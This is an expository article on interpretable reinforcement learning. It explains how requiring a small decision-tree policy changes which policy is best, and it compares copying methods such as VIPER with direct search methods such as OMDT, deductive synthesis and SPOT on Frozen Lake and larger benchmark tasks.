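# How requiring a simple, explainable policy changes which policy is best

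## Policies, limits on their complexity, and how the best policy can change

In the study of decisions over time, a policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent should take in each situation it can meet. The agent may be a robot, a piece of software or a hospital team. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, produces policies, as do older methods from operations research. The best policy for a task is often long and irregular, such as a table with thousands of entries or a neural network. People who have to read, check or carry out a policy need something shorter. Requiring a short policy can reduce performance, and it can also change which plan is best. A designer who trims the long policy may therefore end up with a poor rule and miss a good short one.

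### States, actions and return

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes the situation at one moment: the position of a piece on a board, or a patient's vital signs. In each state the agent takes an action. The action brings a reward, which is a number and may be negative, and moves the agent to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. (This is the "Markov" part: the past matters only through the state it has led to.) Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, write an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition function T that gives the chances of each next state, and a distribution T₀ over starting states. A policy π is then a function from states to actions,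 and its return is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The unrestricted optimum is the policy with the highest J when there is no limit on complexity.

A decision tree policy chooses actions using yes-or-no tests on features of the state. The agent starts at the top of the tree, follows the branch that matches each answer, and takes the action at the end. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests the agent may have to answer before it reaches an action. A tree of depth three has at most eight endings, or leaves, so it can use at most eight different actions, even if the task offers more.

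### Why people want to read a policy

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) studies rules for rationing ventilators when a hospital runs short. Doctors and nurses apply such rules under great stress, which favours rules they can follow step by step. They also have to stand up to public debate, which is hard if people can't see which inputs the rules use. Age, for example, strongly predicts how a COVID-19 patient will fare, but ethicists disagree about whether a triage rule may use it.

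Engineers also prefer simple policies because they are easier to prove correct. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a decision tree with 31 nodes, counting tests and leaves, to play a toy version of Pong in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in trials, but an automatic checker found that when the ball started near the edge, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers traced the fault to one region of states and added a test at the top of the tree to handle it. The checker then proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each check took under five seconds. The neural network they had derived the tree from did not fail on that start, but they had no way of knowing whether it failed on others.

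Another worry is that an agent has learned the wrong thing. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, list misaligned goals and shortcut behaviour among the faults that readable rules would help people detect and correct. They admit that there is no agreed definition of "interpretable", and call this the field's biggest challenge.

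Instead of defining an explainable policy, researchers mostly test whether a person can work out the policy's action by hand in reasonable time. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, call this "simulatability" and apply it to trees of limited size. *SPOT* (2025), a later method for training such trees, rests on the same idea. The size limit is necessary because a policy can be a tree and still be too large to follow. A tree with seven tests is easy to follow, but Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes to reach a perfect score on the Atari version of Pong, and their tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757, far more than anyone would read. Eight years later, Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, still complain that trees converted from trained policies are often too complex to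 understand.

An alternative that looks easier is to keep the complex policy and add an explanation to it. The explanation may mark the inputs that most influenced a decision, or it may be a small tree that approximates the whole policy, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a surrogate model. However, *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) points out that a simple approximation can be almost as accurate as the original model and still behave very differently on some inputs, misleading the people who rely on it.

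When a policy is simple by construction, such as a small decision tree, there is no gap between the explanation and the policy, because people read the same tree that makes the decisions. But that tree must then achieve a high return on its own. A small tree that only explains a complex policy should match that policy closely. If the tree makes the decisions instead, a close match is useful only when it also brings a high return, and a tree can match a complex policy closely yet get a much lower return.

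### Two ways to write down the limit

Let c(π) stand for the complexity of a policy, for instance the number of tests in its tree. A complexity cap sets a hard limit k:

maximise J(π) over all policies π with c(π) ≤ k

A complexity price subtracts an amount λ from the return for each unit of complexity:

maximise J(π) − λ · c(π) over all policies π

Bertsimas and colleagues wrote the cap in this form for models that predict rather than act. They look for the model with the lowest error among those with complexity at most ℓ. Solving this problem for every ℓ gives a Pareto front, the set of models for which every simpler model is less accurate. They measure a model's complexity by the number of elementary steps needed to build it from nothing. For a tree, each step adds one test, so the complexity is the number of tests.

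They also acknowledge that the count misses something. In an example with iris flowers, they compare two trees that each have three tests, a depth of two and two misclassified flowers. One tree starts with a test that already sorts the flowers fairly well, while the other starts with a test that sorts them badly and only makes sense once the reader has seen the rest. Most people would find one easier to explain than the other, but c(π) is the same for both because it is a stand-in for what people can follow. Whether to cap c(π) or penalize it is a separate choice that has its own consequences.

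### Two roads to a goal

In this invented example, a traveller stands at junction A and wants to reach a goal. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, reaching the goal adds 10, and falling into a pit subtracts 10. The journey ends at the goal or in a pit. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

The short road requires a left turn at A, a right turn at B and a left turn at C. A wrong turn at B or C leads into the pit. The long road requires five right turns, starting with the one at A, and a left turn at any later junction on it also leads into the pit. Only B has a signpost.

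| Policy | Tests | Journey from A | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at A and C, right everywhere else | no limit | short road, three moves, goal | 7 |
| Always right | 0 | long road, five moves, goal | 5 |
| Always left | 0 | left at A, left at B, pit | −12 |
| Right if there is a signpost, otherwise left | 1 | short road, three moves, goal | 7 |

With no limit on complexity, the traveller takes the short road and earns 10 − 3 = 7. If the policy can't contain any tests, it must choose the same action everywhere, which leaves only two options. "Always right" earns 10 − 5 = 5, while "always left" incurs penalties for two moves and a pit, for a total of −12. The best simple policy therefore takes the long road, which the best unrestricted policy never uses.

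A designer might try to get a simple policy by trimming the optimal one, which goes left, right, left. Most people asked for the single action that best summarises it would say left, since that matches the optimum at two of the three junctions on the short road. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that this kind of majority vote is the correct way to fill a leaf for a one-off decision in which every error is equally bad. But here the decisions come in sequence, and always going left puts the traveller in the pit.

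Counting agreement only at the places a rule actually visits doesn't always identify the better rule. It does in the road example, where "always right" leaves the short road at once and matches the optimum at four of the five junctions it visits, while "always left" matches at one of two. But Bastani and colleagues give an example where it fails. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest prize, worth T, is behind a side door just before the left end, and a prize worth T − α, where α is less than 1, is at the right end. With nine squares on either side of the start, T is 30. "Always left" visits ten squares and disagrees with the optimum only at the square with the door, where it walks past and collects nothing. "Always right" also visits ten squares and disagrees with the optimum at nine, but collects more than 29. Counting errors favors the worse rule here because it ignores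 how much reward each error loses, which some copying algorithms take into account.

Back at junction A, suppose the rule may now contain one test. "Is there a signpost?" is enough: go right if yes and left if no. The short road is open again and the return is back to 7. If each test carries a price λ, the one-test rule scores 7 − λ and "always right" scores 5, so the best policy switches from the short road to the long one at λ = 2. (This charges for each test written in the tree. Charging every time the traveller asks the question would give 7 − 3λ, since the short road has three junctions, and the switch would come at λ = 2/3.)

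### Why the first turn depends on the later ones

The unrestricted optimum has a convenient property: one can work it out backwards, one state at a time. From C the best the traveller can get is 10 − 1 = 9, by turning left. From B it is 9 − 1 = 8, by turning right. At A, left is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and right is worth 5, so left wins. In general the value V(s) of a state under optimal play satisfies the Bellman equation,

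V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Each state has its own maximum, and choosing the action in one state does not tie anyone's hands in another.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the choices in a tree policy are no longer independent, because all the states in one leaf must share an action. The value 7 for turning left at A assumed a right turn at B and a left turn at C. If the tree cannot make those later turns, 7 is the wrong value for turning left at A, and fitting a simple rule to the optimal first action is, in their word, "irrelevant". *SPOT* makes the same point about training, that a tree policy cannot be judged on a fixed list of states and correct actions because the tree changes which states come up.

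In an ordinary MDP, the same policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the best policy for a given tree, by contrast, may depend on the starting point. In the two-road example, a traveller who starts at C earns 9 with "always left" and −11 with "always right", whereas at A "always right" earns more. If some journeys begin at C and the rest at A, "always left" becomes the better one-action rule once more than 17 in 37 journeys (about 46%) begin at C. The best simple policy may therefore change with the mix of starting points.

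Ordinary MDPs are also convenient because memory never helps, but under a complexity limit it can. A traveller who follows the rule "begin with left, then do the opposite of your last turn" goes left, right, left and earns 7 without looking at any signposts. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the best tree policy may need to use the history in this way. They confine their own method to memoryless policies, which use only the current observation, because history-dependent policies are impractical to compute and use. Someone has to decide whether memory counts as complexity, and in this example that decision changes the best score by two points.

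### Three things that can change

"The best policy changes" can mean several things, and they are worth keeping apart.

Requiring a simple policy can change the action in a particular state without changing anything else of interest. The signpost rule is to turn left at every junction on the long road, where the unrestricted optimum is to turn right. A traveller starting from A never reaches that road, so both policies give the same route and the same return, even though they differ in four states.

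Limiting a policy's complexity can change the whole strategy. When the traveller has no test available, the long road becomes the best choice instead of the short one, and the traveller relies on different junctions and runs different risks. A single early difference in action can be enough to change the strategy, whereas many small differences do not add up to a new one.

Changing λ can reverse the ranking of two policies. The signpost rule beats "always right" at λ = 1 but loses to it at λ = 3. The ranking of training methods can also depend on the complexity limit. Vos and Verwer compared ways of obtaining tree policies on a set of small MDPs. With no limit on size, copying the optimal policy exactly into a tree reproduces its full return, so no other method can do better. With depth limited to three, searching directly for the tree with the highest return did at least as well as copying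 on most of the problems, given enough computing time. A claim that one method is better than another therefore needs to include the complexity limit.

### The price of interpretability

The price of interpretability is the return of the unrestricted optimum minus the return of the best simple policy. For the traveller, it is 7 − 5 = 2 if the rule may contain no test, and zero if one test is allowed. It is found after the search, unlike λ, which the designer chooses beforehand. A single test recovers the whole loss of 2, so the test is worth including as long as λ is less than 2.

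Bertsimas and colleagues used the term "price of interpretability" for predictive models. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin applied it to reinforcement learning in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022), where they prove that the price is zero for a class of mazes. It may not be zero for other problems. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found that even the form of policy that best balances readability and performance depends on the problem.

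The loss from requiring a simple policy is harder to measure than to define, because measuring it requires knowing the best simple policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that finding the best tree policy is NP-hard even when there is only one decision to make, which in practice means that no known method does it quickly on every large problem. Experimenters usually know only how far some simple policy falls short of the optimum. That shortfall combines the loss from requiring simplicity with any further loss from not finding the best simple policy. For example, the designer who summarised the short road as "always left" falls 19 points short of the optimum. Even the best rule without a test would lose 2 of those points, and the other 17 come from picking the wrong rule.

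## The frozen lake: crossing with a decision tree of depth three

Frozen Lake is a game that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning methods. An agent has to cross a grid of ice squares to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slides to either side with probability 1/3 each. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

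Vos and Verwer used the standard 4×4 and 8×8 maps and designed a harder 12×12 map. In the map below, S is the start, G is the goal and each O is a hole.

```
column   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
row  0   S  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row  1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row  2   .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O
row  3   .  .  .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  .  .
row  4   .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
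row  5   .  O  O  .  .  .  O  .  .  O  .  .
row  6   .  O  .  .  O  .  O  .  .  .  .  .
row  7   .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row  8   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  .  .  .
row  9   O  .  .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  O  O
row 10   .  .  .  .  .  .  G  .  .  .  .  .
row 11   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The tree chooses each move by testing the agent's column and row, with tests such as "is the column 6 or lower?" A tree of depth three has at most seven tests and eight leaves to cover the whole board. The best unrestricted policy crosses the lake in 92% of attempts. To see how close a tree of depth three can come, Vos and Verwer compared two ways of finding one. VIPER is the copying method that Bastani and colleagues devised for their Pong trees. OMDT ("optimal MDP decision trees") is Vos and Verwer's own direct search.

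### How VIPER copies a teacher

In copying, the complex policy is the teacher and the simple one is the student. Fitting the student only to recordings of the teacher's states and actions can let errors compound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A student that errs in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than Tε, because one mistake can take it to states where the teacher never goes and where it has learned nothing. Their remedy, DAgger (from "dataset aggregation"), lets the student act, labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, adds these to the data and fits the student again.

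DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, which led it to favour the worse rule in the corridor example. Ross and Bagnell (2014) give a starker example in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. A student that immediately drives off a cliff can agree with the expert almost all the time, because the expert keeps going straight once past the edge.

VIPER keeps DAgger's loop but takes account of what mistakes cost. It needs two numbers from the teacher: V\*(s), the return the teacher can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a), the return if the agent takes action a in state s and the teacher takes over from the next step. Each round has four steps:

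1. Run the current policy (the teacher in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the pile from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the pile, picking each state with probability proportional to V\*(s) − min Q\*(s, a), the amount that the worst possible action there would lose.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses one test at a time, takes whichever test separates the actions best at that point, and never goes back to revise it.

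After the last round VIPER tries out all the trees and keeps the best one.

The weights in step 3 make the tree much smaller. On Atari Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, Bastani and colleagues needed 127 nodes to score 20 with VIPER and 3,459 with plain DAgger. For a perfect score, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER.

Neither method guarantees much about very small trees. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of DAgger's policies loses no more than roughly uTε compared with the teacher. Here u is the largest loss a single mistake can cause, T is the number of steps, and ε is now the error rate, over the whole pile, of the student that fits the pile best. Suppose that student still disagrees with the teacher in 30% of the states. Over 100 steps the bound then allows a loss of 30u, which guarantees nothing in a game worth at most 1 unless u is very small. Bastani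 and colleagues prove a tighter bound for a weighted version of DAgger, but they concede that it does not apply to decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that, in practice, a tree that approximates the teacher poorly also performs poorly.

Depth three is also not what VIPER was for, since Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could verify.

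### How OMDT searches for the best tree

OMDT has no teacher. It starts from a well-known way of solving an MDP as a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The programme is

maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

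subject to, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = T₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a) · T(s′, a, s), summed on the right over all s′ and a.

The constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. In the two-road example, a traveller who always turns right has x = 1 for "right" at each of the five junctions on the long road and x = 0 everywhere else, so the objective is −5 + 10 = 5.

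Solved as it stands, the programme gives the unrestricted optimum. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables that force the policy to be a tree of a given depth. Each test must use exactly one feature and one threshold. The tests send every state down to one leaf, each leaf holds exactly one action, and a state has to take the action of the leaf it lands in. A last constraint ties the tree to the frequencies:

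x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s and 0 if not. When π(s, a) is 0, the frequency has to be 0 too. M only has to be large enough never to get in the way otherwise. Vos and Verwer set it to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at their discount factor of 0.99, which is the frequency of an agent that stays in one state for ever and repeats one action.

A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches for the best tree. The return of the best tree found so far is a lower bound on the optimal return. Gurobi gets an upper bound by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and can only raise the best achievable return. It then fixes more and more of the variables, which brings the upper bound down. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when the two bounds are within 0.01% of each other, so no other tree of that depth can do better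 by more than this tolerance. If time runs out first, the solver still returns its best tree, along with an upper bound on the return of any tree of that depth.

The optimization problem for the 12×12 lake has 2,360 variables and 6,495 constraints, and Vos and Verwer estimate that there are 10¹⁴ possible depth-three trees. In the worst case the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OMDT also needs every transition probability of the MDP, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator.

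### Results on thirteen tasks

Vos and Verwer ran both methods on 13 tasks at depth three, three times each, with a limit of two hours per run. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher by solving each MDP exactly beforehand, so a low score can't be due to a poor teacher. The scores below are returns normalised so that 0 is the return of an agent that moves at random and 1 is the unrestricted optimum. A score can be negative because a small tree that always makes the same mistake can do worse than random moves.

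| Task | VIPER | OMDT | OMDT's tree proven optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Robot crossing a 5×5×5 cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Ordering stock for a shop | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Traffic lights at a crossing | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR (an artificial puzzle) | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
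| Rebooting computers, network 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| Rebooting computers, network 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| Rebooting computers, tree network | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

OMDT won on eight tasks, lost on two and tied on three. Vos and Verwer report 11 wins out of 13, counting the ties as wins. One of the losses was by 0.01. The other was a clear loss to VIPER on tic-tac-toe, where VIPER reached 0.80 in about 21 seconds and OMDT had reached only 0.43 after two hours.

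The tic-tac-toe result is evidence about the solver and very little evidence about small trees. This was the largest of the 13 tasks, with 2,424 states, and after five minutes OMDT's tree was still slightly worse than random play. At depth two, in the same two hours, OMDT found a tree that scored 0.61. Any depth-two tree is also allowed at depth three, so the depth-three search stopped well short of the best possible tree. VIPER's tree proves that a score of at least 0.80 was possible.

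A lack of running time doesn't explain VIPER's weaker results on the lake. VIPER finished on the 12×12 map in 196 seconds on average, and OMDT had already reached 0.63 after five minutes. Vos and Verwer argue that extra running time would not easily improve VIPER's results.

In 8 of the 13 tasks, the best tree from OMDT scored 0.92 or more, which Vos and Verwer describe as close to optimal, so requiring a small tree reduced performance little or not at all in those tasks. For the cube, they also ran dtcontrol, a program that turns an optimal policy into a tree without changing any of its actions. The resulting tree needed 68 tests, while OMDT's tree performed equally well with seven.

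Requiring a tree of depth three loses 0.04 on the 4×4 lake and 0.05 on the 8×8 lake, on this normalised scale. We know these losses because OMDT proved its trees optimal on both lakes. On the 12×12 lake the solver ran out of time, so a better tree of depth three may exist, and we know only that the loss is at most about 0.32.

### Two trees on the 12×12 lake

Vos and Verwer print one tree from each method. Read off square by square, they amount to the following rules.

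| Tree | Columns | Action by row |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 0–10 | rows 0–6 left; rows 7–8 down; rows 9–11 right |
| VIPER | 11 | row 0 left; rows 1–2 up; rows 3–7 down; rows 8–11 up |
| OMDT | 0–1 | rows 0–6 left; row 7 down; rows 8–11 up in column 0 and right in column 1 |
| OMDT | 2–6 | rows 0–10 down; row 11 right |
| OMDT | 7–11 | rows 0–10 down; row 11 left |

Both agents start by choosing "left" in column 0, which is safe because they either bump into the edge or slide up or down. They drift down the side of the board and can't step into the holes in column 1. The unrestricted optimum often passes through the right-hand side of the board instead, so the depth limit changes the overall route rather than only a few turns.

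The two trees first differ in column 0 at row 8, directly above a hole. OMDT's tree has "up" there, and since agents never move backwards, the agent can't fall in. VIPER's tree has "down", so the agent falls in one time out of three. Near the goal there is a second difference. On the bottom row, OMDT's tree steers the agent towards the goal from both sides, while VIPER's has "right" everywhere in the bottom rows of the first eleven columns and carries many agents straight past. Over 10,000 runs, OMDT's agent reached the goal 66% of the time and VIPER's 11%. (Working out the chances from the map and the printed trees gives about 67% and 12%.)

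VIPER had enough leaves to cover these places, but it uses four of its eight on column 11. Those four steer an agent coming down the last column around the hole in row 2 and away from the one in row 9. These rules are useful to the teacher, which often goes there, but not to VIPER's own agent. Vos and Verwer say that VIPER's agent never reaches this region, which is nearly right. It can drift into the lower part of column 11 after overshooting the goal, but it can never reach the top.

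Another test in VIPER's tree has no effect because both of its branches lead to "left". That leaves three actions for the other eleven columns, and the choice among them depends only on the row. Changing only the action on the square above the hole, from "down" to "up", would raise the agent's chance of getting across from 12% to 23%.

These are single trees, and VIPER's three runs differed a good deal (mean 0.19, standard error 0.09). The printed VIPER tree may be worse than the method's average.

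### Adding up the lost return

An identity explains what has gone wrong. For any policy π,

J(π\*) − J(π) = the expected sum, over the states s that π itself visits, of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))

where π\* is the unrestricted optimum. (With discounting, the term for step t also carries a factor γᵗ.) Bastani and colleagues prove it as the basis for VIPER's weights, and Ross and Bagnell prove a version for any two policies, which goes by the name of the performance difference lemma.

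To see why it holds, suppose the agent follows π for some number of steps and then switches to the optimal policy π\*. If it switches immediately, its return is J(π\*). Each step of delay lets π choose one more action, which lowers the return expected from the current state s by V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s)). If the agent never switches, its return is J(π), and the losses along the way add up to J(π\*) − J(π).

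The sum includes only states that π visits, so mistakes in other states don't affect it, and a leaf that prevents them doesn't improve the policy.

The two-road example shows this in numbers. Each junction has an optimal turn, and a wrong turn carries a fixed penalty if the traveller makes optimal turns afterwards.

| Junction | Optimal turn | V\* | Cost of the wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 7 | 2 |
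| B | right | 8 | 19 |
| C | left | 9 | 20 |
| The four later junctions on the long road | right | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 17, 18, 19, 20 |

"Always left" visits A, where left is the correct action, and B, where the rule loses 19. "Always right" loses 2 at A and nothing after that. These losses equal the amounts by which the two rules fall short of the optimum.

Suppose a copying method chooses between these two rules using data only from the optimal policy, which travels through A, B and C. It gives "always left" a penalty of 19 for the mistake at B. It gives "always right" a penalty of 2 at A and 20 at C, or 22 in all, so it picks "always left". The individual penalties are all correct. The error comes from counting the 20 at C, because a traveller who turns right at A never gets there.

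The second round corrects this. The student goes left at both A and B, and those two visits are added to the data. The totals become 38 for "always left" and 24 for "always right", so the method switches to the better rule. With only two actions, the wrong action is always the worst one, so VIPER's weights equal these costs. Plain DAgger, which only counts disagreements, would never switch. It starts with one error for "always left" and two for "always right", and each further trip by "always left" adds one error to both counts.

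### Why the student's own visits were not enough

VIPER collects its students' visits too, in every round after the first. So why did it still waste half a tree on the lake?

The identity measures each policy on the states that policy visits. A copying method can't do this for a tree it hasn't run yet, so it compares all the candidates on one dataset, which contains every visit made by the teacher and earlier students. Ross and colleagues note that the first few students may visit states that stop mattering as the policy improves, but those visits stay in the dataset. A large tree can get all of those states right, but a tree with eight leaves can't, and the dataset may give more weight to states that the finished policy won't visit. Vos and Verwer make the related point that the theory behind copying assumes the student can express everything the teacher does.

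More rounds do not always help, and a slightly richer student can make things worse. When the traveller's rule could contain no test, the method found the best rule, "right everywhere". Now suppose the rule may contain one test, "is this junction A?", but cannot tell the other junctions apart. Of the four possible rules, "right everywhere" is still the best, with a return of 5, while "left at A, right elsewhere" goes into the pit at C and earns −13. These two rules differ only at A, where right is 2 worse than left by the teacher's values, so "right everywhere" can never score better, whatever visits the pile contains. In every round the method will therefore choose a rule that turns left at A, and every such rule ends in the pit.

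Ross and Bagnell describe the same failure with two roads, a short one along a narrow strip between cliffs and a longer, safe one. If only the expert can stay on the narrow road, a student trained on the expert's values still takes it, even when the student could have driven the safe road.

Something similar may explain an odd result on the 12×12 lake. As the depth limit rose from two to three to four, OMDT's score rose from 0.34 to 0.68 to 0.81. VIPER's score fell from 0.30 to 0.19 at depth three and was still 0.19 at depth four. With only three runs, the drop could be chance, but VIPER showed no visible gain from two extra levels of tests.

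Copying explains only part of VIPER's shortfall. In the XOR task the next state is random whatever the agent does, so every policy visits the same states and there are no wasted regions. VIPER still scored only 0.34. The cause there must be CART, which picks one test at a time. The correct action depends on two numbers jointly, and no single test on one of them helps much, so CART has little basis for choosing. At depth two, OMDT solved the task perfectly and VIPER scored 0.13. CART may also cause some of the shortfall on the lake, and the test with "left" on both sides looks like a sign of this. Running VIPER with a better tree-fitting algorithm would have separated the two causes, but Vos and Verwer did not do this.

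Ross and Bagnell instead suggest scoring each action by what the current student, rather than the teacher, would go on to earn. For the traveller this works at once. If the student's rule is "left at A, right elsewhere", then left at A is worth −13 and right is worth 5. But their guarantee for this method depends on training in the states that the best simple policy would visit. Nobody knows those states before finding the policy, and Ross and Bagnell knew of no method that was sure to find them. OMDT avoids this problem by computing the visits and the tree together. A state that the tree never reaches has a frequency of zero, so the action there doesn't affect the objective.

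## Larger problems: whether direct search still beats copying

OMDT ran out of time on the 12×12 lake, which has only 144 squares. Many problems have hundreds of thousands of states, or are available only as a simulator for trying out policies. OMDT suits neither kind because it needs every transition probability. Later methods can search for small trees under these conditions, but they give up some of OMDT's guarantees, and their results compared with copying are mixed.

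### Ruling out whole families of trees

A copying method usually starts from one optimal policy, but a problem can have many, and some fit into much smaller trees than others. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) found optimal trees of depth two for problems where the optimal policy from a standard solver did not fit into a tree of depth five. Copying the solver's policy exactly would have missed these smaller trees.

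In other cases, giving up a little performance makes the tree much simpler. One example is a maze in which a robot's moves go astray 10% of the time. The optimal policy takes 12.8 moves on average and needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped passage in one corner, and uses fewer tests because it allows poor moves inside that passage.

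Deductive synthesis looks for the best tree of a given depth. It starts with all trees of that depth and discards many at a time.

1. Let every state choose its own action, from among the actions that at least one tree in the family would take there. Ordinary methods solve this easier problem quickly, and no tree in the family can beat the result.
2. If the result is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the family.
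3. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether any tree in the family produces this policy. If one does, it is the best in the family, so keep it.
4. If none does, split the family in two and repeat the steps on each part.

If the traveller may not use a test, the family contains only two rules, "always left" and "always right". Choosing freely at every junction gives 7, but that requires turning left at A and right at B, which no rule without a test can do. Splitting the family leaves one rule in each part, worth −12 and 5, so the search ends.

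The split matters a lot in larger problems. When the logic solver finds no suitable tree, it returns a small set of states that cause the conflict. The method then looks for two trees that differ in only one feature, threshold or action, where at least one of the two takes the desired action in each of those states. It splits the family on that difference.

Deductive synthesis, like OMDT, needs the full model. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that it finds the best tree if it runs to completion, but most of their runs reached the 20-minute limit first. They compared it with OMDT on 21 problems, at depths one to eight. On the smaller problems the two did about equally well, though OMDT was slightly better on the 12×12 lake. On the larger ones, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT never did better. On some of these, deductive synthesis came within 1% of the optimum while OMDT barely improved on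 a tree with no tests.

### A million states can be an easy problem

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested their trees on much larger problems, comparing them with dtcontrol's exact copies of an optimal policy. Four of the five problems below model computing or communication protocols, and the fifth is a version of Pac-Man. A state is "relevant" if the optimal policy can reach it and more than one action is available there. Scores use the same scale as in the comparison of VIPER and OMDT, so dtcontrol's trees always score 1.

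| Problem | States | Relevant states | Tests, exact copy | Tests, direct search | Score, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-20 | 1 million | 624,000 | 393,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 2,395 | 1,258 | 0 | 1.00 |
| firewire-f-36 | 212,000 | 376 | 12 | 14 | 1.00 |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 673 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |
| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 1,147 | 12 | 8 | 0.85 |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a small tree. In both firewire problems few states are relevant, and dtcontrol took a second to write the optimal policy as a tree with 12 tests. On the second problem, direct search took 52 minutes to find a tree with four fewer tests that scored 0.15 worse, which few people would consider worthwhile.

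The first two rows overstate the advantage of direct search. Its trees may name an action that is unavailable in some states, and the policy then picks at random from the available ones. In these two problems a random choice is good enough wherever the named action is unavailable, so a tree with no tests is optimal. An exact copy can't use this. Much of the difference therefore comes from what each method accepts as a tree. Readers may also find "otherwise, do anything" an unsatisfying rule.

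Direct search on its own found no good small tree for a network protocol with 1.5 million states. Andriushchenko and colleagues started instead from dtcontrol's exact tree, which had 236 tests and a depth of 19. They took one branch at a time, held the rest of the tree fixed, and searched for a smaller replacement that kept the policy within 1% of the optimum. In half an hour they examined 34 branches and replaced 24. The final tree had 22 tests, a depth of six and a score of 0.99.

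Copying supplied the starting tree, and direct search removed 90% of it. The same procedure did less for a problem with 23,000 states, where running it for an hour cut the tree from 841 tests to 452, still far too many to read. It also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest tree, because replacing one branch at a time may miss a new strategy that only helps when several branches change together.

### Improving a tree step by step

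*SPOT* adapts policy iteration, a classic way of solving MDPs, and it too needs the full model. It alternates between computing the value of every state under the current tree and searching for the tree whose actions would be best if the current tree were followed from the next move on.

Fixing the values makes the second step much easier, because each state's contribution no longer depends on what the new tree does elsewhere. The search can use branch and bound, which repeatedly divides the set of possible trees and discards the parts that can't contain the best one. This search branches only on the tests and the leaf actions, whereas OMDT's solver also branches on variables for every state. On one firewire problem, a single step took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, compared with more than three hours for Gurobi.

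But the best tree under the old values may not have the highest return. Suppose the traveller can ask only "Is there a signpost?" and starts with the rule "always right", which earns 5. The best rule is to turn right at the signpost and left elsewhere, which earns 7. Under the old values, turning left at A is worth −13, because the old rule would then turn right at C and fall into the pit. Left turns on the long road also end in a pit. If every junction counts equally, as in *SPOT*'s experiments, the second step keeps "right" wherever there is no signpost, so the return stays at 5 however often the two steps repeat.

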